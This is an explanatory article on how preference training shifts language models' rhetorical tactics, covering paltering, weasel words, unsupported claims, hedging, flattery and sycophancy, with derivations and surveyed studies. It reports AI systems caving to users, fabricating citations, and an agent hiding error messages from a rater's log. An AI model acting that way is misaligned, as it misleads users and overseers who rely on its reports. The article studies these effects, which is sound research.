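# How preference training changes the rhetorical tactics of language models

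## Training stages, rhetorical tactics and how changes are counted

Preference training is a late step in building a chatbot. A language model that can already answer questions produces several answers, a judge (a person or another language model) picks the better ones, and further training makes answers like those more likely. The method helped turn programs that only continue text into usable assistants, but its weakness is that the judge rewards whichever answer looks better at the time. An answer can look better because it is true and useful, but also because it is confident, is long, or does not mention a flaw.

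To find out how often that happens, researchers count particular rhetorical tactics in a model's answers before and after the training. The model usually goes through many other changes between the two counts, so interpreting them requires some knowledge of those changes.

### The stages and the signal in each

Training begins with text prediction. The model's internal numbers are adjusted so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next in a text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. This stage doesn't use anyone's opinion of an answer. The result is a base model, which may continue a question with an answer, with more questions, or with whatever tends to follow such a question on the web. A base model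 may already have trained on instructions, however. The Olmo 3 team deliberately mixed them, along with written-out reasoning, into the later part of base training.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model learns to imitate example answers, so it can pick up a tactic from them whether or not any rater would have approved of it. For InstructGPT, an early assistant from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 prompts with example answers, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

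Other models now write many of the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, uses nine million examples from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers by finished assistants such as DeepSeek-R1. If raters shaped those assistants, supervised fine-tuning can pass on the raters' tastes indirectly, so ratings can influence a model before it is trained on any of its own.

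The third stage builds a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of the judges. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

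Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so the scores reflect whatever judges tend to prefer, whether that is accuracy or confidence.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximizing

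$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{drift from the starting model}$$

where drift is a measure of how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty matters because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. At this stage InstructGPT practised on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all. Every judgment came from the reward model's guess about what a rater would have liked.

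Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, has the same goal but works without a separate reward model. It trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The model can therefore learn from any regular difference between preferred and rejected answers, including differences nobody intended to teach.

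An answer can be labelled "preferred" even if nobody preferred it. For about half of Olmo 3's chat pairs, the developers marked an answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) as chosen and one from a much smaller model (Qwen3 0.6B) as rejected, without a judge looking at either. GPT-4.1 judged most of the remaining pairs.

Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A rule or a test replaces the reward model. In mathematics, Olmo 3's checker returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so a charming style adds nothing to the reward. But the label can mislead here too, because the same Olmo 3 stage includes open-ended chat, where a language model scores each answer's quality between 0 and 1.

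The order varies as well. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of their eight stages, after mathematics, coding and tool use, because they consider its reward the easiest to game and want to limit the model's exposure to it. A study that compares "the final model" with an earlier one may be measuring the effects of any of these signals, or of several at once.

### The tactics

Paltering, a term from research on negotiation, means misleading someone with true statements (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014, *Artful Paltering*). In one of the paper's experiments, a used car has failed to start twice in the past year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. "This car has never had problems" would be a lie. A seller who palters replies that the car drives smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. Both statements are true, but they lead the buyer to believe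 that the car has had no problems.

Paltering misleads through true statements, whereas in a lie of omission the seller only fails to mention the breakdowns. Of 65 executives whom Rogers and colleagues surveyed, 80% thought their own paltering was honest, while people on the receiving end judged it about as harshly as lying. A buyer who doesn't know about the breakdowns can't tell that anything is wrong, so it is reasonable to suspect paltering wherever raters judge answers without checking them. The negotiation researchers define paltering partly by the speaker's intention, but nobody can determine intention from a model's answer. In practice, a count of paltering is therefore a count of answers whose true statements leave a false impression.

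In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) count paltering and three other tactics. Empty rhetoric is fluent, attractive wording that adds no information. An unsupported claim (the paper's "unverified claim") is a confident assertion made without evidence, whether or not it is true. Weasel words are vague qualifiers, such as "many experts say", that let a speaker avoid making a checkable statement.

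Hedging is any wording that weakens commitment to a claim, and weasel words are the evasive kind. A doctor who says that a drug "may" help because trial results conflict is hedging appropriately. The instructions that Liang and colleagues gave their judge list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical weasel words, so a justified "might" may be counted as one.

Persuasive framing, the broadest of the tactics, means choosing emphasis, order and appeals to move the reader toward a conclusion. Honest answers can do this too, and every answer has to present its points in some order.

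An invented example shows them side by side. Suppose a shop's assistant has these notes on an electric bicycle: it goes 60 kilometres on a charge when new, the battery loses a third of its capacity in the first year, and nobody has tested it in the cold. A customer asks whether the battery lasts. The left-hand column, read from top to bottom, gives the assistant's answer.

| The answer | Tactic | Reason for the label |
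|---|---|---|
| "This bike is pure freedom on two wheels." | Empty rhetoric | Without it, the customer would know no less |
| "A new one goes a full 60 kilometres on a single charge." | Paltering | True, but the question was about lasting, and the lost third is missing |
| "Its battery outlives anything else at this price." | Unsupported claim | The notes contain no comparison with other bikes |
| "Many riders feel that battery life can vary with a range of factors." | Weasel words | Unnamed riders and unnamed factors, when the notes hold an actual figure |
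| "We have no cold-weather tests, so the winter range might be lower." | Hedging (honest) | It reports a real gap in the notes |
| "The sale ends on Sunday, so picture Monday's ride to work." | Persuasive framing | A deadline and a pleasant image push toward buying |

Some of these labels are debatable. The sentence about 60 kilometres is framing as well as paltering, and a reader who applies the labels more strictly might treat the "freedom" line as ordinary advertising. Most labels in this research come from an imperfect judge, a language model. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the score between Liang and colleagues' judge and the majority of human annotators was 0.21 for weasel words, about 0.4 for paltering and empty rhetoric, and 0.80 for unsupported claims.

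### Points, ratios and odds

The usual measure is tactic frequency, the share of answers in which a given tactic appears at least once, so an answer with one weasel word counts the same as an answer with twelve.

This makes the measure sensitive to length. Suppose each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported claim, independently of the others. A five-sentence answer then has about a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a ten-sentence answer about 40%, even though the rate per sentence is the same. This matters because preference training often makes answers longer. In a fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, before filtering, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues limited the gap to 100 tokens in their chat data for that reason.

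The same change can be stated in several ways. If a tactic appears in 10% of answers before training and 20% after, its rate has risen by ten percentage points, or doubled (a 100% increase). Researchers also use the odds ratio. Odds are the number of answers with the tactic divided by the number without it, so here they rise from 10/90 (about 0.11) to 20/80 (0.25), an odds ratio of 2.25. Researchers like odds ratios partly because counting the answers without the tactic instead, which fall from 90% to 80%, gives the reciprocal, 1/2.25. A plain ratio lacks this symmetry, because the share of answers with the tactic doubles while the share without it falls by only a ninth.

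Two published studies measured model behavior before and after different stages of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% before Olmo 3's DPO stage to 32% after it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) found that open models made up citations at a rate of 4.8% before any post-training (all training after base training) and 56.7% after it.

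| Change | Percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.02 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.50 |
| 12% to 32% (Blank and colleagues) | 20 | 2.7 | 3.45 |
| 4.8% to 56.7% (Naboulsi) | 51.9 | 11.8 | 26.0 |

A study that gives both the starting and final rates lets readers calculate the change for themselves. Other measures are easier to misread. An odds ratio of 26 does not mean that fabrication became 26 times as common, and a doubling from 1% to 2% matters little to users. The most confusing measure is a percentage increase that could be either relative or in percentage points. Liang and colleagues write that empty rhetoric "increased by 39.8%" after their training. From a starting rate of 20%, that could mean a rise to 59.8% if the increase is in percentage points, or to about 28% if it is relative.

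### What "before" and "after" refer to

Papers use "before and after" for three different comparisons. The broadest compares a base model with a finished assistant. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Naboulsi's citation figures also compare a base model with a finished assistant, but they show a change in the opposite direction.

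The two results need not conflict, because the tasks are different, but neither isolates the effect of ratings. An assistant has been trained on both demonstrations and ratings, and it also differs from its base model in answer length and the basic ability to follow a request. Base models are also hard to prompt fairly. A model that ignores a request for sources will not invent any. Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following alone could explain the rise, and that showing that the reward caused it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

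A narrower comparison is between the fine-tuned model and the same model after preference training. Both have already been trained on demonstrations, so any difference must come from the preference stage. The rise from 12% to 32% that Blank and colleagues found is a result of this kind. The comparison requires checkpoints, saved versions of the model from each stage, which most companies don't release. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three open base models whose developers released them: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B.

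It isolates the feedback, but the feedback need not reflect anyone's approval. Blank and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 pairs and found no examples of a model caving in to a user. But the large model that wrote many of the chosen answers caves in far more often than the small model that wrote the rejected ones. A model trained on those large-against-small pairs alone caved in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred reduced the rate to 0.6%. In Tülu 3 8B, whose developers used a GPT judge to pick the pairs, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on large-against-small pairs, the rate more than doubled. The same stage can therefore strengthen or weaken a habit depending on where the pairs come from, and a change at that stage is evidence about approval only if approval decided the pairs.

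The remaining comparison trains a finished assistant further, as in the experiment on four tactics by Liang and colleagues. They call their starting model a "base LLM", although in their samples it already talks like a polite shop assistant. This design can also isolate the effect of feedback, and it gives the experimenter the most control, since copies of the same starting model can be trained with different rewards. It measures the effect of an extra round of training, because earlier ratings have usually shaped the starting model already. A tactic that already appears in most of that model's answers can't become much more common.

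## Why training on approval should change how often a tactic appears

If raters score answers slightly higher when they contain a tactic, training on those scores should make the tactic more common. The size of the increase depends on the score difference, how strongly the training discourages change, and how common the tactic was at the start. This relation is short enough to derive by hand if training reaches its goal exactly.

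The derivation starts from Rafailov and colleagues' goal of reward minus β × drift, with drift normally measured from the fine-tuned model. Imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. The move gains the difference between their rewards. Its cost depends on how much further training has already raised the second answer than the first, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by β. At the best compromise no such move pays, so reward minus β × ln(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. Solving for the new probability gives

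$$\text{new probability} = \frac{1}{Z} \times \text{old probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

where r is the answer's reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of 2.7 if β is 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 if β is 0.1. The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its later use in control theory and reinforcement learning.

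### From single answers to a tactic

Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that contain some tactic, and p′ the share after training. Adding up the new probabilities of all the answers with the tactic, doing the same for those without it, and dividing one sum by the other removes Z:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ with the tactic}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ without it}}$$

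Both averages are over the starting model's own answers. Ideal training therefore multiplies the odds of a tactic by a fixed ratio, which is another reason to report odds ratios.

When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the change simplifies to

$$p' - p \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{tactic}, r)}{\beta} = \frac{p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}}{\beta}$$

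The covariance is positive when answers with the tactic tend to score above average. The reward gap is the average reward of answers with the tactic minus the average reward of answers without it.

Suppose a tactic appears in 20% of answers, β is 1, and every answer with the tactic scores exactly one point more than every answer without it. Training then raises the odds of the tactic appearing from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.68, which is a frequency of about 40%. The straight-line approximation gives 20% + 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 36%. If answers with the tactic score one point lower instead, the odds fall to 0.092 and the frequency to about 8%. The formula therefore predicts that training can make a tactic either more or less common, depending on how the tactic affects the score.

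| Frequency before | After, gap +1 | Straight-line estimate | After, gap −1 | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 40.5% | 36.0% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 26.9% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 96.1% | 99.0% | 76.8% | 81.0% |

The same one-point advantage raises a tactic's frequency by 23 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but by less than 2 percentage points if it starts at 1%, because of the factor p(1−p). The training redistributes probability among answers the model already gives, so it can change the tactic's frequency only if some of those answers use the tactic and others don't.

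A published frequency usually averages over many prompts, so it is risky to put into the formula. If a tactic appears in 40% of answers to half of the prompts and never in the rest, the average is again 20%, but a one-point gap raises it only to about 32%.

A weak preference can still have a large effect. If a judge picks the answer with the tactic 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of only 0.2. With β at 0.1, that gap can raise the tactic's frequency from 20% to 65%. Raters might not notice a preference this weak in their own choices.

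### Tactics that rise without earning anything

The reward gap compares averages, so it can be positive for a tactic that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and an unsupported claim appears in 30% of the long answers and 10% of the short ones. The reward is one point for a long answer and zero for a short one, whether or not it contains an unsupported claim. With β at 1, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 73%, and the share of answers with an unsupported claim rises from 20% to about 24.6% (0.73 × 30% + 0.27 × 10%).

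An auditor who compared rewards would find a gap of 0.31 in favor of answers with unsupported claims, because three quarters of those answers are long. Comparing answers of equal length would show no gap, and would show that 30% of long answers still contain an unsupported claim after training. Lowering β also shows whether a tactic earns reward directly or becomes more common only because long answers do. As β shrinks, the rate of a directly rewarded tactic approaches 100%, while the rate of unsupported claims can never pass 30%.

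Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call such traits hitchhiker traits and show that a covariance rule applies to them in every kind of training, ideal or not. In each training step, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplies each answer's probability. Biologists know this rule as the Price equation, and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes its original use for changes in gene frequency. The rule can explain a change but not forecast one, because it requires the model from after the step.

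Soubki and colleagues' experiment on a small language model is better evidence that hitchhiking happens. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four answer options, and included a user's guess at the answer in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and they did three training runs per condition. They then tested how much a wrong guess could influence the model's answers.

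When the guess had been right half the time, one of three runs ended up following almost every wrong guess. At 75% and 90%, two of three did. At 10% and 25%, and in a control without guesses, the effect stayed near zero. This threshold makes sense because, with four options, a guess that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance. The runs within a condition differed only in their random seeds, so a useful guess could lead to copying but did not always do so. The models became sycophantic even though no judge had rated anything, so a rise in sycophancy alone does not show that a model is seeking approval.

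### From raters' choices to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reasoning to training on human preferences. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. They prove that ideal training increases sycophancy exactly when the covariance between agreement and the exponential weight, averaged over prompts, is positive. (Their β is the inverse of Rafailov and colleagues', so a large β in Shapira and colleagues' paper means a weak penalty.) When optimization is weak, this condition reduces to a positive reward gap, meaning that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

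Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives far more weight to the few best answers. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a general construction. In a numerical example, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are brilliant and score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.15. With β at 1, training raises agreement from 20% of answers to 26%. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.5, agreement falls from 20% to 8% because the brilliant corrections outweigh everything else. Audits of reward models usually report the average reward gap, which therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when training is mild.

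In this analysis, the reward gap comes from the raters. To measure their bias toward agreement, Shapira and colleagues take every pair in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, and average the results. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, this average equals the reward gap. If the choices fit the model poorly, the bias guarantees a reward gap in the same direction only if it exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

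Whether a tactic that wins most comparisons becomes more common can depend on the strength of training. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because the fawning answers lose so heavily. Very weak training would therefore make agreement a little rarer. At β = 1, however, its odds rise by 35%, because training removes the fawning answers and makes the others more common. A tactic that raters punish only when it is crude may therefore survive in a subtler form.

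Measurements of raters' preferences are only beginning to explain why raters would favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes are the reason, sycophancy should grow most when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

Their proposed remedy is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they identify the one closest to the ordinary result of training, and show that subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of each agreeing answer produces it. In terms of Rafailov and colleagues' β, the amount is

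$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ with agreement}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ without it}}\right)$$

The same correction would work for other tactics. In the example with long answers, a penalty of 0.27 on unsupported claims holds them at 20% overall by lowering their rate in long answers from 30% to about 25%. But someone has to detect the tactic during training, and a model trained against a faulty detector learns to exploit its faults. Liang and colleagues' judge agreed poorly with people about weasel words, so a penalty based on such a judge could easily teach a model to be vague in ways that the judge misses. Shapira and colleagues do not test the minimal penalty, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

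They did test how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. The prompts were factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models.

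The reward favored an error on many prompts, but on most it favored the correction, and there the theory predicts less sycophancy. The two sets of answers also differed in style, since one instruction asked for support and the other for rigor. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from the reward favoring an encouraging tone, and they did not control for length. Some prompts also fit the definition badly. One of the three they drew at random as illustrations asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct.

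They next checked whether the gap predicts behavior. A different model wrote N answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best (best-of-N sampling). As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had favored agreement and fell on the others. Some match was expected because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. The result is still informative because the gap was measured on instructed answers but predicted sycophancy in another model's spontaneous ones. An RLHF-trained version of that other model was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned predecessor, but this is a single before-and-after pair, with no copy trained on a different reward.

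### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also create a reward gap without liking the tactic, because they lack information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever outcome seems better under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, both standard RLHF and DPO then maximize how good the behavior looks to the rater.

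For any way of behaving, the apparent value equals the true value plus the average amount by which the rater overestimates, minus the average amount by which the rater underestimates:

$$\text{apparent} = \text{true} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

When no behavior both looks best to the rater and is best, the best-looking behavior has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best one. The rater must therefore overestimate its value more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means sacrificing real value to make a good impression. They prove that at least one must occur if the same events always look the same to the rater.

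They illustrate each with an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads its log. In one example, the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. A successful installation looks the same with or without the command, but a failed one no longer appears in the log, and the rater may assume that the agent never tried. If the rater is not suspicious enough of missing messages, hiding errors earns the most reward. Every remaining line of the log is true, so this tactic closely resembles paltering. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent switches on a long, tedious log. A rater who distrusts missing messages teaches the agent to produce the tedious log every time, and padding in a chatbot's answers might arise in the same way.

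In four simulations of these examples, standard RLHF never found the best behavior. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs, it found the best behavior in three of the four, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices were consistent with several sets of goals, and the agent kept hiding errors. A rater's exact beliefs are also hard to determine outside a simulation.

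The theorem compares the trained system with the best possible one, not with the system before training, so it doesn't show that training makes deception more frequent. The odds formula does compare the system before and after training, once we replace r with the apparent reward. Suppose that before training, a shop's AI assistant palters in 20% of its answers about an electric bicycle's battery, and that two raters both want the customer to know the truth. A rater who has read the shop's notes might score a paltering answer one point below an honest one, while a rater who hasn't might score it one point above. With β at 1 and otherwise equal rewards, ideal training would reduce paltering to 8% with the informed rater and raise it to 40% with the uninformed one.

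Raters are likely to see only part of an agent's work more often. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) notes that inspecting everything an agent does takes more resources as its tasks grow more complex, so evaluators rely on partial evidence. Even a rater who sees everything may misjudge its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem that feedback given after the outcome is known might reduce.

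### Where real training departs from the ideal

These predictions assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which it does not. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the usual algorithms optimize substitutes that only approximate the stated goal. These algorithms also learn from answers the model happens to produce, so a tactic that appears once in a million answers may never come up during training, however highly the reward model would have scored it.

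Putting a published β into the odds formula can give a badly wrong estimate of the size of the change, because β may not mean what a paper's settings suggest. Developers often adjust it during training to keep the drift near a target, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). The penalty can also be coded incorrectly. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined four common ways of programming it and found that only one pushes the model in the right direction on average. Another gives no push on average, so training with it should resemble training without a penalty, whatever β is. The version in GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trained stably in their tests but does not optimize the stated goal.

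A real model may be unable to represent the ideal mix of answers. If so, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training with a low β will concentrate the model on a few high-scoring outputs. The tactics in those outputs would become nearly universal and the others would almost disappear, and the average reward gap would explain little of this change.

DPO can even shift probability toward answers that no rater preferred. The preferred answer can become more likely relative to the rejected one while both lose probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents cases in which the preferred answer became less likely and answers with the opposite meaning became more likely, especially when the preferred and rejected answers were similar. A tactic could spread this way without appearing in any answer that a rater chose.

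## What human raters and reward models favor

Researchers don't need to train a language model to test whether raters or reward models favor a tactic. They can check whether the tactic appears more often in the answers that raters preferred in existing comparisons. These are real judgments, but raters may have preferred those answers because they were longer or more accurate, not because of the tactic. Researchers can also write two versions of an answer that differ only in the tactic and have people or a reward model compare them.

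The studies below cover confidence, hedging, padding, vagueness and flattery. None of them labels answers for paltering, perhaps because a labeller would have to know what each answer left out.

### Confident wording

Raters catch fewer factual errors when an answer sounds confident. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, and others included one to sound authoritative, assertive and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors. The researchers checked about 60 answers per instruction themselves. The table excludes refusals.

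| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the group where the researchers found the most. Few answers were checked, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could partly be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for chance to explain.

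A separate group of raters scored overall quality, and their scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). That correlation doesn't control for length or correctness. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and in an earlier test by Hosking and colleagues, refusals lowered quality scores more than any other error. Raters may therefore have marked answers down for being unhelpful as much as for being timid.

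In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' scores. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models, and made two copies of each answer. To one copy they added a line stating high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10), and to the other a line stating low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had the low-confidence line and the worse answer had the high-confidence line, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without the added lines.

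Here the reward for confidence is clear, with length and correctness held exactly fixed. But the confidence is expressed as a number at the end of the answer, which chatbots rarely give unless asked.

### Hedging

Human raters appear to slightly dislike hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and found them in 4.47% of chosen answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also a little rarer in chosen answers (2.72% against 2.95%), so raters in these datasets mildly preferred answers with neither.

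One explanation is that a plain statement already sounds confident. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers about 90% of the time, as often as on answers that began with a phrase like "I'm certain". They relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that hedged answers are more often wrong. When the same researchers asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, answers with expressions of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Raters who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject more hedged answers too. The dataset counts can't separate the two explanations, because they don't compare answers of equal correctness.

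The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedging much more heavily than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with answers built from common openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86, so plain statements led hedged ones by 5.9 points. In the human data, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. If that means 45.5% against 54.5%, the Bradley–Terry model implies a lead of only about 0.18. The comparison is rough because the opening was most of what the reward model scored, but a small preference among raters seems to have become a large one in the model.

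Preference data can instead favor hedging. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) studied whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice in one field would prefer it in others. As a harmless comparison, they trained a copy of the model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one in each pair labeled "chosen". The politer answers turned out to be 29% longer, with 37% more hedge words.

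They then scored 799 new pairs and measured the rank correlation between the difference in score and the difference in hedge words. It rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. Training on a thousand pairs was enough to produce a mild preference for hedging where there had been almost none, which suggests that whether a reward model favors hedging depends on the dataset rather than on a fixed property of reward models.

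It is less clear that the model learned to reward hedging itself, because the politer answers were also warmer and less specific, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the others did. Language models wrote the pairs, and no person chose between them. As a side effect, the retrained model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of test pairs, up from none. The harmful answers contained more hedge words than the sound ones, and Puri and Prakash suggest hedging as a possible cause, but the harmful answers were also more reassuring.

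### Padding, lists, jargon and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test with altered pairs, covering length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each so that it had more of that feature. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways too, they had the model rewrite the new version to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

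Four reward models and three general chatbots acting as judges then chose between the same answers. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the features differed a great deal:

- Lists: the models preferred them in 89.5% of pairs. People mostly did too, so the reward models disagreed with them on only about 13%.
- Length: the models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs.
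- Jargon and vagueness: the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, so tossing a coin would have matched human judgment better.

Vagueness here means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In the paper's example, the vague answer says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the original names visceral fat and the risk of diabetes. Counts of hedge words would miss this kind of vagueness because it doesn't use words like "might" or "some". It is closer to empty rhetoric than to hedging, and the reward models favored it while people did not.

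The test isolates length less cleanly, because the longer answer in the paper's example also specifies jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone. Some of the models' preference for length may therefore be a preference for detail. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters' quality scores also rose with length, until answers became repetitive.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. Raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. But in the altered pairs, where little except the jargon differed, people liked jargon less than the training data would suggest. A likely reason is that answers with technical terms were often better in other ways, and the reward models learned to reward the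 terms themselves.

Adding training pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature partly reduced the reward models' disagreement with people. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, so the extra pairs widened that gap.

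### Flattery and agreement

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, as would be expected if they were indifferent to flattery. Chatbots acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with a chatbot may therefore reward flattery that the human raters would not have rewarded.

Flattery usually comes with agreement, and researchers have studied agreement for longer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices published by Anthropic. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. The model correctly predicted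 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. A six-point advantage corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24.

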